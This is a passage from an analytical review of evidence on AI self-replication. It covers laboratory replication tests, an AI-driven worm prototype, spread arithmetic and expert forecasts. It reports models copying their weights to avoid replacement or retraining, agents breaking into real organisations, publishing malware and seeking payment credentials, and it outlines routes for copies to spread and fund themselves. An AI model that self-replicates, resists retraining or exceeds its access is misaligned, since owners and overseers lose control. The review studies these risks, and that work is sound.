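| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 4 | 13% of 31 | 13% of 31 |

It is legitimate either to count refusals or to leave them out, depending on the purpose. A refusal shows nothing about what a model could do, so a measure of capability should exclude it. But refusals should count in an estimate of what happens when a customer asks a commercial model to replicate itself.

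Refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because anyone can retrain the model or reword the request. The same Qwen3.5 model refused 62 per cent of the time with one target, 78 per cent with another, and never with a third.

Critics focused on the targets. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, objected that the test environments were too weak. The team concedes much of this in its paper. The targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and real websites rarely keep such useful login details in the same places. The team also thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and possible to break into, but it did not test this.

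But weak targets inflate only the break-in rate, and most of the failures came after the break-in. The larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs but got a copy working in only 9. Claude Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 of its runs and produced 6 working copies. Opus 4.6, released three months later, took control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Opus's success rate therefore rose from 16 to 81 per cent entirely because the newer model was better at installing the copy, a step that a tougher website would not have affected.

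Air and colleagues add that many failures after the break-in happened because an agent ran out of working memory or a file transfer timed out, and they don't regard these as limits on capability. That is a generous reading, since an unattended copy would run into the same problems. But the causes of these failures suggest that fairly ordinary engineering could raise the success rates.

In 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and several partners built a prototype AI-driven computer worm and released it on a closed test network with a more varied set of machines, including Linux, Windows and household devices. An ordinary worm carries fixed attacks and stops spreading once people repair the flaws it relies on, but this one generated a new attack for each machine. It also ran its open-weight model on the machines it had taken over, so it didn't need computers belonging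 to its maker or an AI company.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives success rates in his newsletter for what appears to be the same prototype. The prototype found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it about 53 per cent of the time, and then copied itself in 88 per cent of cases. Multiplied together, these rates give about 37 per cent for the whole sequence. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying stage.

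Those helper tools may explain why copying was the Toronto worm's most reliable stage but the weakest stage for most of Palisade's models. The comparison is loose because the models and machines differed. Neither team tested models on realistic, varied targets while also making them work out the copying for themselves, so 37 per cent is probably too high for a system with no human help. It is a fairer guide to what a criminal could achieve, since a criminal could also write helper tools.

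### Large models that install small ones

In Palisade's experiment, Opus 4.6 installed the weights of the larger Qwen model rather than its own, which stayed on Anthropic's servers, where it had no access to them. The copy could keep running if somebody switched Opus off, but it would have Qwen's abilities, and Qwen's success rate against the same target was 19 per cent. None of the 29 successes counts as self-replication under the Fudan team's definition, which requires a copy to be able to do what the original does.

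Air and colleagues include the 81 per cent result as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. This is reasonable, but it makes the figure a forecast about other models.

A similar mismatch is central to the argument over Anthropic's October warning. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes several experiments that a hurried reader could mistake for one.

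One experiment tested whether a small model could set up AI software on hardware it hadn't seen before. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types, ranging from hobbyist circuit boards to Apple computers and data-centre chips.

Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers themselves split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 unbranded television boxes, because no single box had enough memory. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly 18 English words a minute. Anthropic estimates that at that speed the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a copy on a new device, and that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to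 51 hours.

The experiment on spreading used eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices, not real television boxes. Each machine had an open port that required no login. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, because it has 744 billion parameters and the imitation devices were far too small for it. On each machine it installed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of its own size. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested completed the sequence.

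Tom's Hardware concludes that the models able to spread reliably are too large to fit on cheap devices. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so about 250 of the best-equipped boxes would be needed just to hold it.

Small models can sometimes complete the whole task. In Palisade's tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen broke in and copied its own weights in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. Both the model and its targets had data-centre chips with plenty of memory. Nobody has demonstrated a model copying itself from one cheap household device to another.

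Zhou and Freeman expect that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer could match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. The Dispute Index notes that they call this a rough estimate, which assumes small models will keep improving as fast as they have in the past. The projection relies on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but success at replication has not risen smoothly with general ability. In Palisade's tests, three successive Claude models succeeded 6, 16 and 81 per cent of the time, and three GPT models 0, 0 and 33 per cent. A small model might therefore reach GLM-5.2's general score and still fail to replicate, or replicate before reaching that score.

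### Copies that make further copies

In Palisade's main test of whether copies could make further copies, the researchers saved the state of each machine that the larger Qwen model had taken over, then used it to start an attack on a new machine. Attacks succeeded in 19 per cent of runs on the original target, 9 per cent on the next machine (10 of 114) and 6 per cent on the one after that (6 of 94). Counting runs in which the model refused, the last figure is 6 of 421, or just over 1 per cent.

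Digital copies of weights are identical and the targets differed, so this result does not show that the copies got worse. The later copies took control of the machine in 94 and 96 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent at the original target, but then failed more often at the installation.

A copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one new copy at a success rate of 9 per cent, and about 16 at 6 per cent. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. These figures do not show whether a copy would get that many attempts outside a laboratory.

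The researchers restarted the process at each machine, so these runs did not show that the agent could spread from one machine to the next unattended. In a stricter variation, the agent had to check that its copy worked and then start the next attack itself. The larger Qwen model managed this in 2 of 32 runs.

Palisade also reports one complete chain, in which the researchers gave a single instruction to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

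This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can replicate itself repeatedly without help. But the task was easier because the researchers had arranged for each machine to find the next one, and all four machines had suitable chips. A single success also doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. If the model's 33 per cent success rate held at every step, about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps without a failed attempt.

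Anthropic's researchers also tested whether copies in a chain could inherit what earlier copies had learned. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate at setting up AI software rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation passed its notes to the next.

This experiment comes closest to combining copying with improvement, since later generations did better than earlier ones. But the improvement came from written notes about a particular job, while the weights stayed the same. The gain would probably level off once the notes covered the usual mistakes. It could still matter for a worm, because whatever one copy learned about an unfamiliar device could help all its descendants.

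### How much the critics' objections cover

Kurtzer wrote that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He was right on all three points about the network test. GLM-5.2 installed a different model rather than a copy of itself, entered through a port that the researchers had left open, and did so because they had told it to.

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) reports similar criticism from Michael Bailey, a security researcher, who considers the method of gaining access trivial and the term "self-replicating" a misnomer. Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, said that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis.

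Zhou and Freeman describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success because of the open port. Centrum.cz reports that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with theirs open, so this condition is less artificial than it sounds. Zhou and Freeman also warn that such a replicator might spread slowly, with its population taking days to double. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the "months away" warning, which depends on the projection rather than on what was observed in the experiments.

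None of Kurtzer's points fully applies to Palisade's chain, in which a model broke in and copied its own weights. He was criticizing one company's post, and his criticism does not prove that AI systems have never replicated themselves.

It is just as easy to read too much into these tests. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told reporters that Anthropic's results worried him even though the conditions were controlled, because a worm that improvises could find its own ways into devices. The Toronto prototype did improvise, which gives his concern some support, but Anthropic's network test adds very little because getting into an unsecured machine takes hardly any improvisation.

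A more demanding test would put a small open-weight model on a closed network of real household devices with their ordinary settings. The model would have no address list, no larger model to direct it and no ready-made tools, and it would have to install its own weights. Researchers could start with none of these aids, add them one at a time, and report how much each one raised the success rate. Existing studies can't separate those effects because they changed the model, the targets and the help at once.

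### Copying without being told

All the success rates above come from tests in which researchers had told the system to copy itself or had built it to spread. Some of the more alarming accounts make this unclear. In the first Fudan paper, a system copied itself before it could be switched off, but it did so because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and ordered the system to replicate.

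There is less evidence on whether models tend to replicate unprompted, and it is more mixed. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' measured capability on the component tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

In another study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a computer cluster and put them under operational strain. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to replicate.

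Human operators routinely start extra copies to handle heavy demand on a cluster. A model that starts too many may be managing the load badly rather than acting on a drive to survive. The excess could still waste money or crowd out other work, and it would be hard to notice because some copying is part of the job. But these copies stay on machines that the operator provided, so starting too many is weak evidence of whether a model would break into someone else's.

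Threats of replacement or retraining have produced behaviour closer to escape. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that another model would replace them. In another 2024 study, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

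The control in the Greenblatt study showed that the prospect of retraining caused most of the attempts. Attempts were rare without that prospect, though the model tested is now several generations old. The second Fudan paper describes cases in which a system working on an unrelated task came across signs of a coming shutdown and copied itself without being told to, but the paper's summary of these cases gives no rate.

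These findings are reasonably consistent if models copy themselves in response to particular situations and don't when they have no reason to, as in most of the institute's tests. Air and colleagues likewise suggest that present systems may lack any lasting motivation to replicate, but they think training models to pursue long tasks could produce one, as the instrumental convergence thesis implies. The experiments so far neither confirm that prediction nor rule it out.

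### The studies and the claim chain

None of these studies had people try to remove a population of copies, and none let the copies do damage, so the table leaves out harm and the failure of human response. The studies also didn't measure a reproduction number under realistic conditions, so the last column records only whether copies made further copies or got better at copying themselves.

| Study | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Sustained growth |
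|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Two models copied themselves on their own computer in 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 trials. | None: the team gave the order. | None: the system already had the machine. | A few copies made a further copy when told to. |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 11 of 32 systems copied themselves to a machine they could log in to. | A few unprompted cases. | None: the team supplied the machine. | None. |
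| Black and colleagues | Models passed many separate tasks, but nobody tested the whole. | None. | Models could deal with providers of computing power. | None. |
| Air and colleagues | An open-weight model broke in and copied itself in up to 33% of runs without refusals. | None: the team gave the order. | Weak: the targets had no defences. | One unattended chain of three copies. |
| Guan and colleagues | A worm devised its own attacks and ran on the machines it took over. | None: the team built it to spread. | Some: the test network had varied machines. | It spread within a closed network. |
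| Zhou and Freeman | A very large model installed a small one on eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. | None: the team gave the order. | Cheap boxes can run a mid-sized model very slowly. | Set-up improved when copies inherited notes. |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | None beyond a cluster the models already ran. | More than half of the models tried to replicate under pressure. | None: the team supplied the cluster. | None. |

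## Whether a copying AI could spread in the real world

In the laboratory tests, researchers usually supplied the machine that the AI copied itself to, and nobody tried to delete the copies. To spread on the open internet, a copy would have to find its own target machines, few of which could run it, and make at least one new copy before somebody removed it.

### The condition for spread

The reproduction number is then the product of three quantities:

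Reproduction number = machines a copy tries before removal × share of them that are suitable × success rate on suitable ones

A machine is suitable if its security is weak enough to break and it has enough computing power to run the model. At the 6 per cent success rate that Air and colleagues measured on the third machine in a chain, a copy has to try about 17 suitable machines, on average, to make one new copy. If one in a thousand reachable machines is suitable, it has to try about 17,000 machines. One in a thousand is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share of reachable machines that are suitable. The table shows how the result changes when one or more of these quantities change.

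| Case | Success rate on a suitable machine | Suitable machines needed | Machines needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6% | 17 | 17,000 |
| Up to ten tries at each machine | 46% | 2.2 | 2,200 |
| A model as good as the best open-weight one tested | 33% | 3 | 3,000 |
| A model as good as Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Smaller weights, so one machine in 100 is suitable | 6% | 17 | 1,700 |
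| Smaller weights and a 33% success rate | 33% | 3 | 300 |

The last row is plausible, because a newer model can be both smaller and better. The Qwen model with the 6 per cent rate needed two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, while the Qwen model that reached 33 per cent, on an easier target, needed only one.

Retries help less than the table suggests. They reduce the number of machines a copy has to find, but the copy still needs about 17 attempts on average for each success. The 46 per cent figure is also correct only if the attempts are independent. If the first attempt fails because the machine has too little memory, the next nine will fail too.

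How fast an AI spreads depends on how long each attack takes and how long each copy lasts, as well as on its skill. A program can check thousands of addresses quickly, but a full attack and installation may take an hour. At one attempt an hour and a 6 per cent success rate, a copy that lasts a day makes 1.44 new ones on average, and a copy that lasts 12 hours makes 0.72. The number of copies would therefore shrink instead of grow if owners found and removed them in half the time.

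*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade on financial markets, applies the same rule to an attack that passes from agent to agent. The spread depends only on the product of contacts and success rate, so defenders can reduce whichever is easier. Cutting either by a third is enough to stop the spread if the reproduction number is 1.44, but if it is 5, the cut must be more than 80 per cent.

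A reproduction number above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak. If a single copy starts with a reproduction number of 1.2, its line dies out by chance about two times in three. The average can also depend heavily on a few copies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how malicious instructions spread among simulated agents through shared material, and found that agents infected early on infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. In one model's results, a single agent infected 19 others. No average covered more than 30 early infections, so that agent alone added at least 0.6 to its model's average. Any estimate of the reproduction number of AI copies based on a few dozen cases will have the same problem.

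### What worms and botnets needed from their hosts

Ordinary malware has met this condition many times. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. It ran on only two families of machine. Morris had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even where a copy was already running, so copies accumulated and slowed the computers so much that their operators noticed. Within days, programmers at several universities had analyzed the worm and sent out fixes. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* lists it among the disasters that showed the need for security norms and laws.

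The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. David Moore and colleagues, who analysed it that year, counted at least 75,000 infected machines and found that the number at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm soon slowed its own spread by clogging the networks it was using. It relied on one flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a fix had been available for six months, and it was stored only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it.

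Kimwolf, a botnet that security researchers began tracking in October 2025, is closer to what Anthropic warned about, because most of the devices it infects are cheap Android TV boxes. XLab, a Chinese security firm, reports in *Kimwolf Exposed* that it took over one of the botnet's control addresses and saw connections from about 2.7 million internet addresses in three days. Household addresses change, so the same device could be counted more than once. XLab estimated from the busiest day that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices.

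Krebs on Security (2026) reports that so many boxes were open because they left the factory with a diagnostic feature that takes commands without a password. Benjamin Brundage, who runs the security firm Synthient, found this in nearly all the models he tested. Home routers normally shield such devices from outsiders, but Kimwolf's operators got past the routers through IPIDEA, a company that rents out access to household internet connections.

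The botnet's weak points were its control servers and its dependence on IPIDEA. Unknown parties took down control addresses at least three times, and the number of active devices XLab could see fell to about 200,000 a day. But the operators had moved to new servers by then, so much of the botnet may have dropped out of XLab's view. After one takedown, Brundage saw Kimwolf recover from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. IPIDEA later appears to have closed the hole.

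The Kimwolf botnet shows that millions of poorly protected machines exist and that taking down servers may not clear them of infection for long. It is weaker evidence that an AI could exploit them alone, because people found the route through IPIDEA and replaced the servers.

### Why a language model is harder to spread

Slammer was 376 bytes long and could run on any machine with the flaw. A language model needs many gigabytes of memory and enough processing power to answer at a useful speed. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who criticized Palisade's targets, asks how noticeable an attacker would be when sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host. That is more than 250 million times the size of Slammer and would take more than two hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second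 connection.

His objection is strongest for the machines best suited to running a model. Powerful chips are expensive, so their owners tend to notice when something else is using them. Few people monitor a TV box's network traffic, but the box can barely run a model. A model is therefore less likely to infect many devices of either kind than the number of vulnerable ones suggests.

In Anthropic's experiment, running one mid-sized model slowly took 15 boxes. If all of Kimwolf's 1.8 million devices were as capable as those boxes, and devices in different homes could work together as well as boxes in a laboratory, the network could run 120,000 copies. Growing from one copy to 120,000 takes about 17 doublings, which at four days each would be more than two months. Slammer spread in minutes, so defenders would have much more time to respond to a copying AI, if they noticed it.

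An AI might avoid some of these difficulties by downloading the weights from a public source instead of sending them from the machine it is on. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Such a download could look like ordinary use, but Hugging Face would have a chance to block it, and the method works only for models with published weights.

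*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto team's prototype worm, which does not need a powerful chip in every host. It installs its model only on machines with a graphics chip. Copies on weaker devices send their queries to those machines and extend the worm's reach. In 15 seven-day trials on a network of 33 machines, the worm spread to 20.4 machines on average, through about five generations. That is roughly the spread expected if each copy made one and a half others.

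This is not a reproduction number for the real world, because the team gave the machines common weaknesses and nobody removed any copies. But owners could not have stopped this worm by fixing a single flaw, as they could with Slammer. By reading published warnings, it exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Defenders could still leave the other copies unable to reason by removing the few machines with graphics chips.

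*Personality self replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers agents that copy their instructions, memories and tools but not the model itself. Almost any small server could host such a copy, whereas far fewer machines could host the model. But the essay predicts that early versions would rely on leading commercial models, whose providers could close the copies' accounts.

### Copies that pay their way

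A copying AI could rent machines instead of breaking into them. In 2024 METR introduced a threat model called "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarize as autonomous agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown. The resources could come from ordinary online work, fraud or theft. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers list "a model that scams people for compute credits" among the forms replication might take.

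Whether a copying AI could spread would then depend partly on money. Suppose that renting a chip costs $48 a day, that a copy earns $60 a day, and that starting another copy takes a week's rent in advance, or $336. The copy saves $12 a day, so it needs 28 days to pay for another. If it earned $90 a day, it would need eight days, and if it earned $40, it would run out of money even if no one tried to remove it. These prices are invented, but they show that a copy needs a reliable profit as well as the ability to rent a server.

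Competition would reduce that profit, because thousands of copies offering the same service or running the same fraud would each earn less. Banks and victims would also learn to recognize the fraud. The number of copies would tend to level off once an extra copy could earn only enough to rent the computing power it runs on. That number depends on how varied the copies' work is and how carefully sellers of computing power check their customers. A seller can refuse anonymous buyers, but a criminal or a front company may pass the checks.

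Two recent examples fall well short of a copy that supports itself. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by Chinese scientists linked to the technology company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In a 2026 test, one of Anthropic's models needed a phone number and tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. It failed at both and found a way to do without the number.

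Anthropic and OpenAI now treat replication as a less urgent warning sign than they once did. Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. These decisions show how the companies rank the risk, but they are weak evidence that it is small, because the companies also benefit from fewer conditions on releases.

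### What AI agents did on outside systems in 2026

METR's August report on the July break-in at Hugging Face found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board during a cybersecurity test in which they should have been working in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organizations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment. In all four, the instructions told Claude to break into a target and retrieve a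 secret, and wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

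Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized the systems were real, though reruns suggested this was partly luck. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says they also reflected biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

The incidents are evidence of opportunity because they show that agents can reach outside systems from tests that are supposed to be closed, and that some of those systems are easy to enter. They also suggest that detection can be slow. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic had the relevant records all along but did not come across them until August. An intruder that lasted seven months could make thousands of attempts to copy itself.

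These incidents show that some models will attack real systems while pursuing a task, and OpenAI's case shows that hundreds of agents may join in. They don't show a tendency to replicate. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Fifteen machines installed Mythos 5's malware package, but the model itself did not spread.

Nobody can calculate a general rate from the incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. In a test Anthropic built to resemble the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The rate from the search averages over many runs in which a model had no reason to leave the exercise,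 while the rates from the test come from a situation designed to tempt it.

None of these incidents produced a self-sustaining population of AI copies. Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. This is one company's claim, and a small, quiet population could go unnoticed, but nobody has reported one.

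### From spread to catastrophe

If AI copies spread, the mildest result would be a persistent nuisance, with copies using electricity and bandwidth on devices whose owners never check them. This would require only that the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes, stay around one while owners neglect their devices as usual. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* reports that Anthropic's researchers recommend preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". Researchers could test for this outcome on a closed network where people remove copies at the rate that owners do in real life.

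Criminals could do more harm with less capable copies. They don't need a reproduction number above one, because they can keep releasing new copies. At 0.8, each copy they release leads to about five infected machines, including the first, before its line dies out. A thousand releases would reach about 5,000 machines.

GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that two worms without AI, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours. GovAI thinks worst-case versions of the two attacks could have cost around $100 billion. There is therefore much better evidence for this kind of harm than for the others, but most of it concerns ordinary malware. To show that AI makes the danger worse, researchers would need to compare an AI worm with a conventional one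 on the same defended network. The AI worm might get into more machines but spread more slowly and be easier to detect.

Loss of control is a much larger claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that reliable replication could make that loss permanent, because monitoring a company's servers or shutting them down would no longer work. It adds that copies better at avoiding detection or making money would replace the rest, as in natural selection.

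The point about servers is right, but people other than developers can also respond. Device owners can unplug machines, internet providers can block traffic, and manufacturers can fix flaws. Selection also needs differences between copies. Exact copies of the same weights have none to begin with, but they could come to differ through their notes and tools, or by retraining themselves. If each generation took days, selection would be slow at first.

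The claim of permanent loss requires evidence that copies could keep replacing themselves while governments and companies seriously tried to remove them. It also requires evidence that the copies would resist control without a person directing them and could do enough damage to overwhelm the response. A slow population on TV boxes might survive because nobody thought it worth removing, but one that shut down hospitals would give governments a reason to disconnect whole networks.

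## What forecasters and expert surveys say

Tests and field records leave the later steps of both the self-copying and self-improvement claims largely unresolved, so people often cite expert opinion instead. A survey measures what its respondents believe and how widely they differ. If half of a thousand researchers expect an intelligence explosion, their belief is evidence about AI only if they know something relevant that other people don't, or if their earlier forecasts of similar events came true.

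### Thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest series of surveys. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences, among other things, when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth edition, published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each event.

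| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Machines beat people at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest edition, the dates in the last two columns are 56 years apart, though they should nearly agree because occupations are made up of tasks. The first date moved by only 19 years between 2016 and 2024, so the choice of question affects the forecast more than eight years of AI progress did.

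Answers about extinction are just as sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, one group gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although the narrower event cannot be more probable. In the 2024 survey, the median for the general question had also reached 10 per cent, with a mean of 18.3 per cent.

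AI Impacts has asked about an intelligence explosion since the first edition of its survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In the most direct question, respondents rate how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. They choose one of five probability bands, and the median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was the middle band, 41 to 60 per cent. Only a random part of each sample received the question, so many fewer people answered it than the table lists.

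The question assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, and it asks about an argument that feedback "could" cause a tenfold speed-up. Someone who thinks such a speed-up possible but improbable might still call the argument broadly correct, so the median answer doesn't imply an even chance of one. The median also stayed in the same band for seven years while language models went from a curiosity to a mass product. Respondents may have been judging the logic, which hadn't changed, or they may have chosen the middle because they didn't know.

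Another question in the 2016 survey asked about a tenfold speed-up in technological progress once machines could do every task better than people. The median respondent gave it a 20 per cent chance within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. The difference matters a great deal for whether governments would have time to respond.

### Months of debate, and little movement

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The 169 participants spent several months making predictions, reading each other's reasons and arguing in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasiveness. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic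 by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure as near 3 per cent and omits the superforecasters' estimate.

Superforecasters could discount the experts' views because people who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to become experts in AI risk. The experts could respond that superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right.

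FRI ran another study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In results published in 2024, the worried group gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and the sceptics gave it 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest they found was METR or a similar organization concluding that AI systems could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected even an event like this to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave some very bad outcome from AI a 40 per cent chance and the sceptics gave it 30 per cent, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

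For copying, this means that a decisive laboratory result might leave most of the disagreement about catastrophe in place.

Differences between survey results can come more from definitions than from opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. But the study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and GovAI thinks a worst-case worm without any AI could cost about that much. An expert could therefore give such an answer without believing in runaway copying.

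### Who had been more accurate

By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled for FRI to check the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not hold systematically different views on extinction from those who were less accurate.

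The superforecasters' error about the olympiad medal weakens any argument that relied on them to show AI would improve slowly. It is a much weaker reason to prefer the experts' 3 per cent. The medal concerns capability, the first step of the chain, and a forecaster who is good at predicting test scores may still be poor at predicting whether governments would contain a dangerous system. Nobody has shown that accuracy in forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting rare catastrophes.

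Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That date passed without such a system.

A small pilot survey by METR (2025) and FRI asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about acceleration more directly. The median expert gave AI progress a 20 per cent chance of becoming three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent. Both figures look low given METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, but that estimate covers a single company, and the survey had only 18 respondents.

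*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that FRI now surveys every month. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming they would, the median date for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

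Survey results are easy to misinterpret. FRI first reported that experts on the same panel gave a "rapid" scenario for 2030 a probability of 23 per cent. It corrected this after a critic pointed out that the question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. If everyone were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23 per cent of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, the answer would be 23 per cent even though everyone gave rapid progress a probability of zero.

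In late spring FRI also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In an article summarized in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg's writers first gave "nobody knows" as the better answer, then concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still worrying.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check than a survey because it describes events month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company automates coding and then AI research in 2027, and AI could move against people as early as 2030. One of the co-authors wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but that his median estimate had already moved to 2028.

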